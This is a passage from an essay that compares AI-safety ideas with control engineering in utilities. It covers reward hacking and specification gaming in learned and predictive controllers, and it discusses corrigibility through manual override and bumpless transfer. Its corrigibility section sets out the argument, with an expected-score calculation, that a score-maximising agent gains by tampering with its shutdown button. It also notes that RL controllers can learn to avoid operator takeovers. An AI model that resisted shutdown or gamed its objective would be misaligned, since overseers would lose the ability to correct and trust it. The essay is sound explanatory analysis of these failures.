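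In one traffic task, the controller drove cars that had to merge onto a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded the controller for the average speed of all cars. Small networks merged the cars, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake.

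The insulin task most resembles the work of a chemical-dosing controller. Every five minutes, the controller read a simulated patient's blood sugar and set a dose. Its reward measured only the risk to the patient's health. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. The safer treatment cost more overall, with insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they based the true reward on cost, as a patient with little money might, but a patient who could afford the insulin might call it a success.

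The proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together, even where hacking occurred. If a water utility saw its pump controller's score and its service improve together for a month, it could not conclude that a stronger controller would also improve both. The experiments support the prediction, although larger networks did no such harm in four of the nine cases. They do not show how often designers write faulty rewards by mistake, because Pan and colleagues wrote theirs on purpose.

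Later experiments on simulated grids, though designed differently, show how much the choice of reward matters. Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with six rewards on a 14-node grid. One reward was a constant amount for every time step that the grid survived, which is close to what an operator wants. The others used line loads, spare capacity or energy losses as stand-ins. Controllers trained on the constant reward survived 87.8% of the time steps, and those trained on the stand-ins survived between 84.5% and 89.1%. Survival should have dropped more than this if the controllers had badly exploited any of the stand-ins.

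The choice of reward made more difference when van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers on a grid that randomly lost lines and then tested them on an undisturbed one. Survival ranged from 45% to 74% depending on the reward, and the constant reward gave 69%. They still judge that the choice of reward has a minimal effect on final performance, whereas *Learning to Run Power Networks* favoured a reward for survival alone. None of these experiments tested whether a more capable controller would widen the gap between the proxy rewards and survival.

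### Emptied batteries and overloaded lines

*PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021), a test environment for local electricity networks, has a clearer gap in its reward. A controller sets capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour for a simulated day. The reward penalises power losses, frequent switching, battery discharge and voltages more than 5% from nominal. Users can add a penalty for batteries that end the day with a different charge from the one they started with, but the reward doesn't include it by default.

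On a 123-node network with loads at 2.5 times their usual size, controllers trained without the extra penalty used the batteries more. Voltages stayed closer to the permitted range, but the batteries finished further from their starting charge. Each simulated day begins with full batteries, so without the penalty, leaving a battery empty at midnight does not reduce the controller's reward. A real network would start the next morning with that battery empty. At normal loads the batteries barely discharged, with or without the penalty. The reward had the same gap at both load levels, but the controller exploited it only when heavy demand made discharging the batteries worthwhile. Fan and colleagues anticipated the problem and added the missing term to the reward, much as Shi and colleagues did when their controllers made too many transformer tap changes.

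A similar failure could occur in wastewater pumping. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (Filipe, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) describes a station in Lisbon that normally holds its tank at about 6 metres. A fuller tank saves energy because the pumps lift the water a shorter distance, but it leaves less room for stormwater. At 7.2 metres an alarm sounds and the plant diverts some wastewater past part of the treatment, and at 8 metres the tank overflows. A controller rewarded only for saving energy would hold the level dangerously high.

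In a 90-day case study, Filipe and colleagues' learned controller used 16.7% less electricity than the existing rule and caused 97% fewer alarms. It had forecasts of the incoming flow, so it could keep the tank fuller in dry periods and make room before wet ones. They could also adjust the trade-off between alarms and energy use. The fall in alarms is good evidence that the controller did not save energy by breaching the alarm limit more often, but alarm counts don't measure whether it met requirements that nobody recorded.

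A controller can also behave badly while earning very little reward. Marchesini and colleagues trained some grid controllers with explicit limits on overloaded lines, by subtracting a penalty that grew when the controller broke the limits. These controllers overloaded lines more severely than those trained without limits, and they also kept the grid running for less time. Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation, because a controller that hacks its reward should be good at collecting it, and these controllers collected little. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the limits made the task too hard for the algorithm to learn.

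### Two live cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail what went wrong with a learned controller on real equipment. DeepMind and Google, working with the building-controls company Trane, tested the controller on two cooling plants, one at a university campus and the other at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Each plant had chillers, which cool water by refrigeration, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors.

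The learned controller and Trane's existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though Trane's rules had been tuned beforehand. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder in some conditions, which reduced the chillers' electricity use by more than it increased the towers' use.

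The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so almost everything else people wanted had to be set as a limit. There were 59 limits on actions, such as the range of a chiller's setpoint, and 24 on later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water supply. Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions. It discarded those that its neural networks predicted would break a limit on readings, and usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. One time in twenty, it tried a different promising combination to gather data. Engineers retrained the networks every day.

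The predictions from an early version of the networks did not depend on the controller's actions. The training data came from the rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same throughout, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the cooling demand alone. Such predictions are useless for choosing an action, because they are the same for all 100,000 combinations of settings.

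The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this fault. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one at a cooling demand of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The early networks' predictions did not respond to such changes. To correct this, the researchers used fewer inputs for each prediction, even when this increased the usual error. They also trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. The reward was already correct, so changing it would not have fixed the fault.

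The limits caused a different problem, because facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to write down every limit in advance as an inequality. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues also noticed that the old controller was taking sensible actions that the new one's limits prohibited, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. A control engineer would call these faulty requirements. They had the opposite effect of a loophole, because they stopped the controller from doing things that people would have accepted.

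The plant went back to its old controller when the learned controller had no permitted action left or broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff on either side could also switch the learned controller off if its recommendations worried them. Trane then had to turn it on again by hand. This fallback needed no diagnosis, because it worked the same way whether the cause was a software bug, a contradictory limit or a bad prediction.

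None of the faults that Luo and colleagues describe came from mismeasured energy use. This is limited evidence against reward hacking, because the 83 limits may have kept the controller from exploiting loopholes. Without limits on the water temperature, for example, a controller could minimize energy use by switching the cooling plant off. The managers struggled to list everything they cared about, and the argument about imperfect objectives starts from this same difficulty.

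### The 47°F setpoint

One behaviour that Luo and colleagues list among the controller's improvements is harder to classify. The building's supply water had to be no warmer than 45°F (7.2°C), as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so when that chiller was set to 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F. Warmer water takes less energy to produce. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45°F.

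Luo and colleagues present this as correcting for a badly calibrated sensor. The actual water temperatures show that whether it did depends on which sensor was right.

| Chiller setpoint | Actual temperature if the main sensor was right | Actual temperature if the chiller's sensor was right |
|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |

If the main sensor was right, the old setting wasted energy by cooling the water 2°F more than necessary, and the new one met the limit exactly. If the chiller's sensor was right, the new setting sent out water 2°F too warm while the display showed 45°F, which would be specification gaming. The true temperature could also have been between the two readings, and part of the difference could be real, because the sensors sat at slightly different points in the pipes.

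The controller's data and actions would be the same in every case. It had no independent thermometer, and nothing in its networks could show whether it was correcting an error or exploiting one. Whether its behavior was a clever improvement or a hack therefore depends on the plant, and a technician could find out in a few minutes with a reference thermometer, but not by examining the reward.

This behaviour does not require learning. A proportional-integral (PI) loop that adjusted the chiller's setpoint until the main sensor read 45°F would also have settled at 47°F. An engineer would call the bad case a sensor fault and recalibrate the sensor. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking can also cover it, if the proxy uses the sensor's reading and the true reward uses the actual temperature, but calling it reward hacking would direct attention away from the sensor.

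The old setting kept the water at or below 45°F whichever sensor was wrong, so the extra energy it used also provided a margin against sensor error. The learned controller saved energy by using up that margin. An engineer could keep part of it by lowering the limit on the main sensor to 44°F, which would use some more electricity.

### Telling the causes apart

An engineer investigating a learned controller can compare the score its model or simulator predicted, the score the plant recorded, and an independent measurement of what people wanted.

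If the predicted score is good but the recorded one is bad, the model is the most likely cause. One industrial energy controller, for example, was cheaper than its rival only in simulation. If the gap between the scores appears on a particular date, conditions have probably changed. Luo and colleagues saw sensor readings jump after recalibration, and chillers become more efficient as soon as their heat exchangers were cleaned.

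If the recorded score is good but the outcome is bad, the fault lies in the reward, the limits or the sensors. An engineer can rule out the sensors by checking them against a reference instrument, then choose between the other two by asking whether any saving would justify the harm. Extra wear on a transformer belongs in the reward because a large enough saving could justify it, but the fire reserve belongs in the limits because no saving would justify leaving a town without water for fires. Luo and colleagues preferred limits partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people.

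The table applies these comparisons to the cases above and to the invented tank controllers.

| Failure | Probable cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries end a busy day low on charge (Fan and colleagues) | Wrong reward | Voltages improve, and a penalty for the missing charge changes the behaviour |
| The networks ignore the controller's actions (Luo and colleagues) | Wrong model | Predictions stay the same when an engineer changes a setting |
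| The tank stays at 2.01 metres | Missing constraint | The score is high, and the sensor is accurate |
| Predictions worsen after a recalibration | Changed conditions | The errors begin on the date of the work |
| The tank fills at the usual hour on a holiday | Goal misgeneralisation | The score falls, but the pumping is orderly and follows the clock |

Some failures had none of these causes. The cooling limits were faulty because they contradicted each other, not because one was missing. The GridMind controller that repeated its actions had not learned the task well enough, and the same may be true of the grid controllers that overloaded lines despite their limits.

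Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can look alike, because in both cases a controller competently does something nobody wanted, but the recorded score distinguishes them. If a controller earns one point for every five minutes the tank level is between 2 and 4 metres, one that hacks the reward by holding the level at 2.01 metres collects all 288 points a day, before electricity costs. A controller that misgeneralises by filling the tank by time of day, and overfills it for an hour on a holiday, loses 12 of those points. The reward was correctly lower for overfilling, but training had never included a holiday.

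Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from an ordinary failure in new conditions, because the score falls in both cases. An engineer can test for it in a simulator by moving the morning demand two hours later without changing the clock. If the controller still fills the tank smoothly at the old hour, it has learned to follow the clock. If it switches the pump on and off erratically, it has no useful response to the new pattern. Either way, the repair is to train the controller on more varied days or to remove the clock from its inputs. The term is still useful as a warning about monitoring, because an alarm for erratic pumping would catch the erratic controller but miss the one that follows the clock.

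Thayer and Overbye's reconstruction of GridMind shows that ordinary testing can leave this question open. With all lines in service, the controller solved all 5,000 test cases, but it used only two of the 3,125 possible combinations of generator settings. Every case began with voltages that were too high, and voltages never fell too low at the loads tested. The controller might have learned to bring voltages into the band, or just two settings that happened to work. An engineer could find out by starting it with voltages below the band.

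## Whether predictive controllers game their specifications

Predictive controllers are a cleaner test of the AI terms than learned controllers, because they have no training that could have gone wrong. If a pump run by model predictive control (MPC) does something nobody wanted, the cause must be the optimization problem people wrote, the measurements and forecasts, or the equipment.

### The optimisation problem

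At each time step *t*, an MPC controller measures the plant's state, x₀, and chooses a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … to

minimise Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k, t + k) + V_f(x_N), with the sum running from k = 0 to N − 1

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k), x_k ∈ X, u_k ∈ U

The horizon *N* is the number of steps in the plan. The stage cost ℓ is the cost of one step, such as an hour's electricity. The model *f* predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a forecast *d* of quantities such as demand. X and U are the limits on states and actions. The terminal cost V_f is a penalty or reward for the plant's state at the end of the plan. Only V_f and any limit on the final state represent what happens after the plan ends.

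Moehle, Busseti and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Energy Management*, describe a routine that repeatedly forecasts, optimises and executes the first action of the plan. These steps don't change the cost function, the model or the limits, so the controller optimises without learning. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that a solver can't get stuck on a plan that is only better than similar ones, standard software finds the best plan exactly.

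Engineers use MPC with two kinds of stage cost. Tracking MPC penalises distance from a setpoint, while economic MPC minimises the bill, as Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC*. A tracking controller with a setpoint of 3 metres keeps water in the tank because its stage cost penalises an empty tank, but an economic controller has no such penalty unless someone adds it.

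### Twelve hours at the pump

Suppose a tank holds 60 cubic metres of water, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 100. The town draws 10 cubic metres an hour, and the pump can deliver up to 20. Pumping costs 1 per cubic metre in hours 0 to 5 and 3 in hours 6 to 11, and the pattern repeats every 12 hours. The controller minimises the pumping bill, and its objective includes no value for stored water. If two plans cost the same, it chooses the one that pumps later.

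The table shows what the controller does with 3-hour and 12-hour horizons. Volumes are in cubic metres, and levels are given for the end of each hour.

| Hour | Price | Pumped (3-hour horizon) | Level | Pumped (12-hour horizon) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
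| 5 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 11 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | | 170 | | 70 | |

For the first three hours, the 3-hour controller can meet demand from the tank, so it pumps nothing. At hour 3 it needs 10 cubic metres by the end of its plan, but all three hours in the plan are cheap, so it waits. At hour 4 the plan includes one expensive hour. The controller schedules 20 cubic metres for hour 5 and waits again. At hour 5 the plan includes two expensive hours, and the controller would pump 30 cubic metres at the low price, but the pump can deliver only 20. It then pumps 50 cubic metres at the high price. Those 50 cubic metres cost 150. Breaking ties towards earlier pumping would lower the total cost only to 150.

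The 12-hour controller pumps the same 70 cubic metres, all at the low price, but it also leaves the tank at its minimum level. Moehle and colleagues explain the same result for batteries. Except in unusual cases, an optimal plan ends with no stored energy, because it could have used any leftover energy to save on generation. The bill of 70 therefore understates the cost of meeting demand, because the controller also used 50 cubic metres that were already in the tank. Over the next twelve hours it has to pump 120 cubic metres at a cost of 120, compared with 220 for the 3-hour controller.

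Human operators avoid both faults. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes a real waterworks with 16,000 cubic metres of tank storage. Its operators fill the tanks before demand peaks and always keep the water level at 3 metres or more, out of a maximum of 10, in case of unexpected situations.

### Paying for what the plan leaves behind

This fault is usually called an end-of-horizon effect, and the usual fix is a terminal cost or a terminal constraint. Suppose the 3-hour controller receives a credit of 2 for each cubic metre in the tank at the end of its plan. It now stores water whenever pumping costs 1 and stops whenever it costs 3. The tank is full by the end of hour 5 and still holds 40 cubic metres at the end of hour 11. The bill is 100, 30 more than with the 12-hour controller, but the tank also holds 30 cubic metres more. Over the next twelve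 hours the bill is 120 with either controller, so the credit has compensated for a horizon that is nine hours shorter.

The credit has to be about right. If it were 4, the controller would also buy water at 3 to collect the credit, spending 220 in the first twelve hours and ending with 80 cubic metres.

A terminal constraint fixes the final level instead of assigning it a price. If the 12-hour controller must return the tank to 60 cubic metres by the end of hour 11, the cost is 160. The ceiling prevents it from storing all the water it needs while the price is low, so it buys the last 20 cubic metres at the high price. This is poor timing, because water is cheap again an hour later.

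The result is different if every plan must end with at least 60 cubic metres. The plan made at hour 0 includes buying the expensive 20 cubic metres near its end. But the plan made at hour 1 runs to the end of hour 12, when water is cheap again, so the controller moves some of that purchase to hour 12. It keeps postponing the rest. At the end of hour 11, it has paid 70 and the tank is at its floor, although every plan ended with 60 cubic metres.

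Azzam and colleagues found the same kind of postponement in a simulated energy system based on a University of Stuttgart campus, with a heat pump, a battery and a hot-water store. Storing heat cost almost nothing. Every plan met the rule for the store's final level by scheduling a discharge late in the planning horizon, but the controller always made a new plan before carrying it out. The stored heat rose far above the level in the reference schedule. The bill barely changed, so nobody would have noticed the buildup from the costs alone.

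Azzam and colleagues' main experiment varied the horizon and the weight of the terminal penalty over 112 simulated three-day runs. Without a terminal penalty, the cost was 23.5% above that of the reference schedule with a 20-minute horizon and 0.09% above it with a 72-hour horizon. With a large enough penalty, the cost was 0.4% to 1% above the reference at every horizon. The simulations assumed perfect forecasts and a plant identical to the model, so they isolate the effect of the horizon, and a real campus would do worse. Azzam and colleagues also warn that the runs without a penalty used up stored energy, which makes the cost of those runs look lower than it was.

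Other designs compensate for limited foresight in different ways. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) gives an example in which a controller with a short horizon favours a small, efficient battery over a large, less efficient one. The paper corrects this with a simple rule that uses only the current energy price to set a target for the large battery at the end of each plan. *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) fixes the battery's final charge. It argues that setting a minimum would have much the same effect, because an optimal plan would almost always end exactly at that minimum.

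Engineers can also check in advance whether a horizon is long enough. *How long is long enough?* (2024) proposes solving the problem twice, once with the lowest final storage level the plant could reach and once with the highest. If the early decisions are the same in both solutions, nothing beyond the horizon can change them. For the pump at hour 0, a 3-hour plan could end anywhere between 30 and 90 cubic metres. The pump must be off in the first hour to end at 30 and run at full power to end at 90, so three hours is too short. With a 12-hour horizon, the pump can stay off in the first hour in both cases.

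### Limits that a controller can buy

A hard limit can leave an MPC controller with no plan. If a burst main takes a tank below its minimum level, no sequence of actions satisfies a rule that the level is never below that minimum, so the solver finds no solution. Engineers therefore often soften such limits by letting the plan break them by an amount *s*, called slack, and adding a penalty ρ · s to the objective the controller minimizes. The controller will then break a limit whenever doing so gives a lower total than obeying it.

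Suppose the tank is at its floor of 10 cubic metres at the start of the last expensive hour, and the penalty is 1.5 for each cubic metre below the floor at the end of an hour.

- To obey the limit, the controller pumps 10 cubic metres now at 3 and 10 in the next hour at 1, which costs 40.
- To break it, the controller pumps nothing now, lets the tank run empty, and pumps 20 cubic metres in the next hour at 1. With a penalty of 15, this costs 35.

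The controller empties the tank to save 5. With a penalty of 2.5, breaking the limit would cost 45, and the controller would obey.

The switch happens at a penalty of exactly 2, which is what the controller saves by postponing the purchase of one cubic metre. Economists call this figure the limit's shadow price, and engineers call a penalty above it an exact penalty. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives the theorem for convex problems. If the linear penalty is large enough, the softened controller behaves exactly like one with hard limits whenever all the limits can be met. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) applies the same condition to the edges of a race track.

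But the shadow price changes with conditions. If the expensive rate rose from 3 to 9, the threshold would rise from 2 to 8. A penalty of 2.5 that had protected the floor for years would then fail on the first day of the new tariff, even though nobody had changed the controller.

Urban drainage is a well-documented case of limits enforced through penalties. When heavy rain fills the storage tanks in a sewer network, they spill untreated water into rivers. *Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2020) explains that the rule that a tank spills only when full makes the optimisation problem non-convex and slow to solve. Designers therefore often let the optimiser choose the overflow freely and penalise it. In the model, the controller could then spill from a half-empty tank.

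*Chance-constrained Stochastic MPC of Astlingen Urban Drainage Benchmark Network* (Svensen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a simulated network of six tanks. The weight on overflow is 1,000 at the tank that feeds the treatment works, 5,000 at four others and 10,000 at the sixth. The weight on flow to the river is only 2, and flow to the treatment works reduces the penalty with a weight of 1. The penalty counts accumulated spill again at every later step, so spilling early adds more to it than spilling late. With weights like these, a needless spill would do little to improve the controller's score. If a spill is unavoidable, the weights favour the place where the penalty is lowest, as the designers intended.

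*Model Predictive Control of Overflow in Sewer Networks* compared this shortcut with the exact rule on a model of Barcelona's sewers. The version with the penalty predicted overflows as well as the exact one and was faster to solve. A loophole in the written problem therefore need not do harm if the penalty is high enough.

Penalties can still interact in ways that designers don't expect. Svensen and colleagues also built a controller that keeps safety margins for uncertain rain forecasts and can reduce a margin in return for a penalty. They noticed that reducing the margin at a tank's lower limit too much would force the controller to reduce the margin at the upper limit too, which could cause an "undesired trade-off". They rewrote one of the constraints to separate the two margins.

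### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

An optimiser can also choose a plan because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose ten pumping plans would each cost 100, and the model's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The estimate for a plan picked at random would be right on average. But the optimiser picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is 90 unless all ten estimates are too high, a chance of about one in a thousand. The chosen plan will therefore almost always cost more than predicted. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and control engineers call the underlying error plant-model mismatch.

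Some losses from bad forecasts have a different cause. Moehle and colleagues simulated a wind farm with a gas generator and a battery for a month. Operating costs were $3,869 with MPC and ordinary wind forecasts, compared with $3,269 for a schedule computed from the actual wind. They attribute the difference to uncertainty, which would raise costs under any controller.

Battery scheduling has a clearer case of a plan that depends on a mistake. A real battery can't charge and discharge at the same time, but including that rule makes the scheduling problem harder to solve, so many schedulers leave it out. Suppose a battery loses 10% of the energy each way, and the price for an hour is −20 per megawatt-hour, so the grid pays customers to use power. A scheduler without the rule can plan to charge 10 megawatt-hours and discharge 8.1 in that hour. In the plan, the battery's level doesn't change,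 1.9 megawatt-hours are lost, and the owner earns 38. If the real battery carries out only the net flow, it charges by 1.9 megawatt-hours and stores 1.71 of them. It will be full earlier than planned, perhaps just before the price falls further.

*The Polyhedral Structure of Energy Storage Operations* (2025) tests schedulers on ten days of Danish market prices and reports that simplified models frequently produce such plans when prices are negative. *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation* (2025) proves, under stated assumptions, that such plans can be optimal only when the price is zero or negative, and that at a price of zero there is an equally good plan without the fault. A scheduler therefore needs the either-or rule only in hours with negative prices. Moehle and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a simplified model of a power line, which permits "artificially wasting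 power" unless the price at a neighbouring point is positive. Engineers call such models inexact relaxations.

The most striking case comes from a planning model, not a live controller. *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2021) examines models that design a power system at the lowest cost, subject to a rule that renewables supply, say, 80% of demand. On windy days the system has more renewable power than it can use. Output lost by switching turbines off doesn't count towards the target, but storage losses do, so the model can meet the target by charging and discharging storage at the same time to use up the surplus. In the paper's illustration, storage that is 80% efficient each way takes in 10 megawatt-hours, returns 6.4 in the same hour and loses 3.6.

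The optimiser can then meet the target with fewer wind farms, and coal plants run more on calm days. In a model loosely based on Germany, carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher when the rule ignored storage losses, and 6% higher when it made renewables cover only a proportional share of them. Part of the increase came from those rules requiring less renewable energy. Making renewables cover all storage losses removed the effect. Kittel and Schill stress that it is an artefact of models and does not occur in real storage, but anyone who uses such a model to plan investments could still build too little wind power.

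### One fault or several

All of these cases fit a broad reading of specification gaming. Supporters of the term can say that it captures what an empty tank, a lightly penalised violation and an impossible battery schedule have in common. In each case, the solver found a plan that scored well because the written problem differed from the real one. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* makes the same connection for systems that learn. It discusses a program that learned to control a simulated cheetah and exploited a flaw in the simulator, which DeepMind includes in its list of specification gaming examples. The essay calls exploiting a simulator the "dual" of over-optimising a reward.

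Control engineers can answer that each effect already has a name, a test and a repair.

| Effect | Engineering name | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan ends with empty storage | End-of-horizon effect | Solve with the lowest and highest final levels | Terminal cost or constraint, or a longer horizon |
| The controller breaks a limit to save money | Inexact penalty | Compare the penalty with the shadow price | Higher penalty, or a hard limit |
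| The plan relies on something impossible | Inexact relaxation or plant-model mismatch | Compare the planned result with the measured one | Better model, or an added rule |

"Gaming" identifies the cause in some of these cases but not others. It fits the controller that empties the tank to save 5, because the penalty was part of the specification and was too low. It also fits the 12-hour controller, which has a low bill and an empty tank. It does not fit the 3-hour controller, whose bill is 170 when it could have been 70. A controller that games its specification should score well on it, and this one scores badly on the bill, its only measure. "Short-sighted" describes it better. For the battery, "gaming" is correct only if the model counts as part of the specification, as it does for Krakovna and colleagues.

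The term's main prediction, that a better optimiser makes a flawed specification more harmful, is harder to apply to MPC than to reward hacking in trained policies, because the MPC solver often finds the exact optimum already. When it does, a faster computer cannot find a better plan for the same problem, but it can allow a longer horizon or a more detailed model, and both tend to help. The longer horizon cut the pump's bill by 100, and in the experiment by Azzam and colleagues it nearly closed the cost gap. The prediction holds up better where the model is wrong, since a controller with more plans to choose from is more likely to find one whose performance the model overestimates. However, the optimizer's curse predicts the same thing and also gives the expected size of the shortfall. The shadow price is more exact still, because it gives the penalty at which the controller's behaviour will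 change.

Calling the behavior gaming also wouldn't change the repair in any of these cases. An engineer who knew only that a controller was gaming its specification would still have to find out whether to change the terminal cost, the penalty or the model.

The best argument for the broader term comes from Kittel and Schill's survey. Model developers confirmed unintended storage cycling in 12 of the 18 European energy models surveyed, but Kittel and Schill found no earlier description of it in the literature. Engineers could explain the effect mathematically but had no name for it, and some modellers may have published distorted results without noticing. A modeller who expected any optimiser to exploit a loosely written target might have checked the storage losses sooner. This is an ordinary engineering check that involves listing the hours in which storage charges and discharges at the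 same time.

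## Whether corrigibility says more than manual override

Unlike reward hacking and specification gaming, which concern how a controller does its task, corrigibility concerns what happens when people interrupt that task. Utilities have always needed a way to stop a controller, and the engineers who build one in assume that nothing in the controller depends on whether it stays in charge. AI researchers developed the idea of corrigibility for systems in which that assumption is false.

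### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

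They argue that most agents would not behave like this by default, and a calculation for an agent that maximises its score shows why. Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps running and 20 if people shut it down, and the chance of a shutdown is 30%. Its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Interfering with the shutdown button might cut that chance to 10% but lower the score for running from 100 to 95. The expected score would then be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, which is higher than if the agent left the button alone.

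Designers could give the agent points for being shut down, but Soares and colleagues prove that too large a reward is also dangerous. At 130 points, this agent would gain by provoking people into pressing the button, while at 100 it would gain nothing by trying to cause or prevent a press. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a full solution, one of which is that any agents the system builds also obey the button, and found no design that met them all. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by the same five requirements.

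An agent has a reason to resist shutdown only if it has a model in which shutdown can happen, an action that changes how likely shutdown is, and an objective it would meet less well if shut down. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that the problem begins only when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code.

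### Three tank controllers and an off switch

The table checks three controllers for the water tank against these conditions.

| Condition | PI controller | MPC scheduler | RL controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that includes the switch | No, it has no model | Only if an engineer adds it | Not explicitly, but training data can have the same effect |
| An action that affects the switch | No direct one | Only through the level that operators watch | Only through the level that operators watch |
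| An objective that shutdown lowers | No, it doesn't compare futures | Depends on how the objective counts manual hours | Depends on how the reward counts manual hours |

The proportional-integral (PI) controller is the easy case, because no term in its formula refers to the future.

A scheduler that uses model predictive control (MPC) compares possible futures, but its model normally covers only water, demand and prices. Suppose an engineer adds to the model that staff take over whenever the water level falls below 2.2 metres, and then pump at full power regardless of price. The scheduler will now keep the level above 2.2 metres whenever that is cheaper than a takeover. It avoids being overridden, but probably no one at the waterworks would object.

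*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) evaluates pump controllers in simulation alongside a fallback policy that takes over at critical conditions, as human operators would. Optimising a controller in such a simulation would also optimise it against the override.

The objective could also favour shutdown. A pump that is off uses no electricity, so if the model counted manual hours as free, the scheduler could lower its predicted bill by letting the level fall to 2.2 metres. The scheduler would then resemble the agent with too large a reward for being shut down.

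A controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) can learn to reduce operator takeovers without a written model of the operators. If takeovers appear in the training data and reduce the reward, training will favour policies that lead to fewer of them. This requires much less than the foresight in the argument by Soares and colleagues.

### Taking over by hand and handing back

Most control loops have an automatic mode, in which the program sets the equipment, and a manual mode, in which an operator does. A hard-wired trip, such as an independent float switch, cuts a pump's power without going through the program. When staff switch off a complex controller, as they could in the cooling trials, a simpler fallback controller usually takes over. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) builds this idea into a learned pump controller by tying it to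 a trusted rule so that it is no less safe than a set benchmark.

Handing control back to an automatic controller is harder than taking it, because the controller's integral term stores accumulated error. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used the PI formula or its three-term version, PID. Many of the loops that an operator takes over will therefore have an integral term.

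Suppose a PI loop sets the opening of the tank's inlet valve, and the level is 0.2 metres below its setpoint. An operator switches to manual and holds the valve at 30% open for 30 minutes, during which the level doesn't change. If the program keeps accumulating the error, with an integral gain of 0.1 per metre-minute, the stored correction grows by

0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.6

where 1 means a fully open valve. When the operator switches back to automatic, the valve jumps by 60 percentage points, from 30% to 90%. To remove the excess, the level would have to spend another 30 minutes 0.2 metres above the setpoint, or less time further above it. This is integral windup, which also kept the pump running too hard in the example of the two wells. An operator might feel that the controller was fighting back, but it had only continued to add up the error.

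Methods that prevent this are called anti-windup. The simplest is to stop accumulating the error in manual mode. Another is tracking, which Calerga's *PID Windup* describes as an extra feedback path around the integrator. The stored correction *I* then follows

dI/dt = K_i · e + (u_actual − u_requested) / T

Here u_actual is the valve's real opening, u_requested is the opening the formula computes, and *T* is a time the engineer chooses. In manual mode, the second term pulls the computed opening towards the one the operator set. With a *T* of one minute, the two openings settle 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02 apart, so the valve moves by 2 percentage points at the handover instead of 60.

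Engineers call a smooth handover between manual and automatic control bumpless transfer, and it is a standard feature of industrial controllers. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that starts automatic mode from the operator's last setting. It can do this even in a loop without an integral term, unless an engineer has switched that option off. *Development of Anti-windup PI Control and Bumpless Control Transfer Methodology* presents anti-windup and bumpless transfer designs for the feedwater system of a nuclear reactor at full power.

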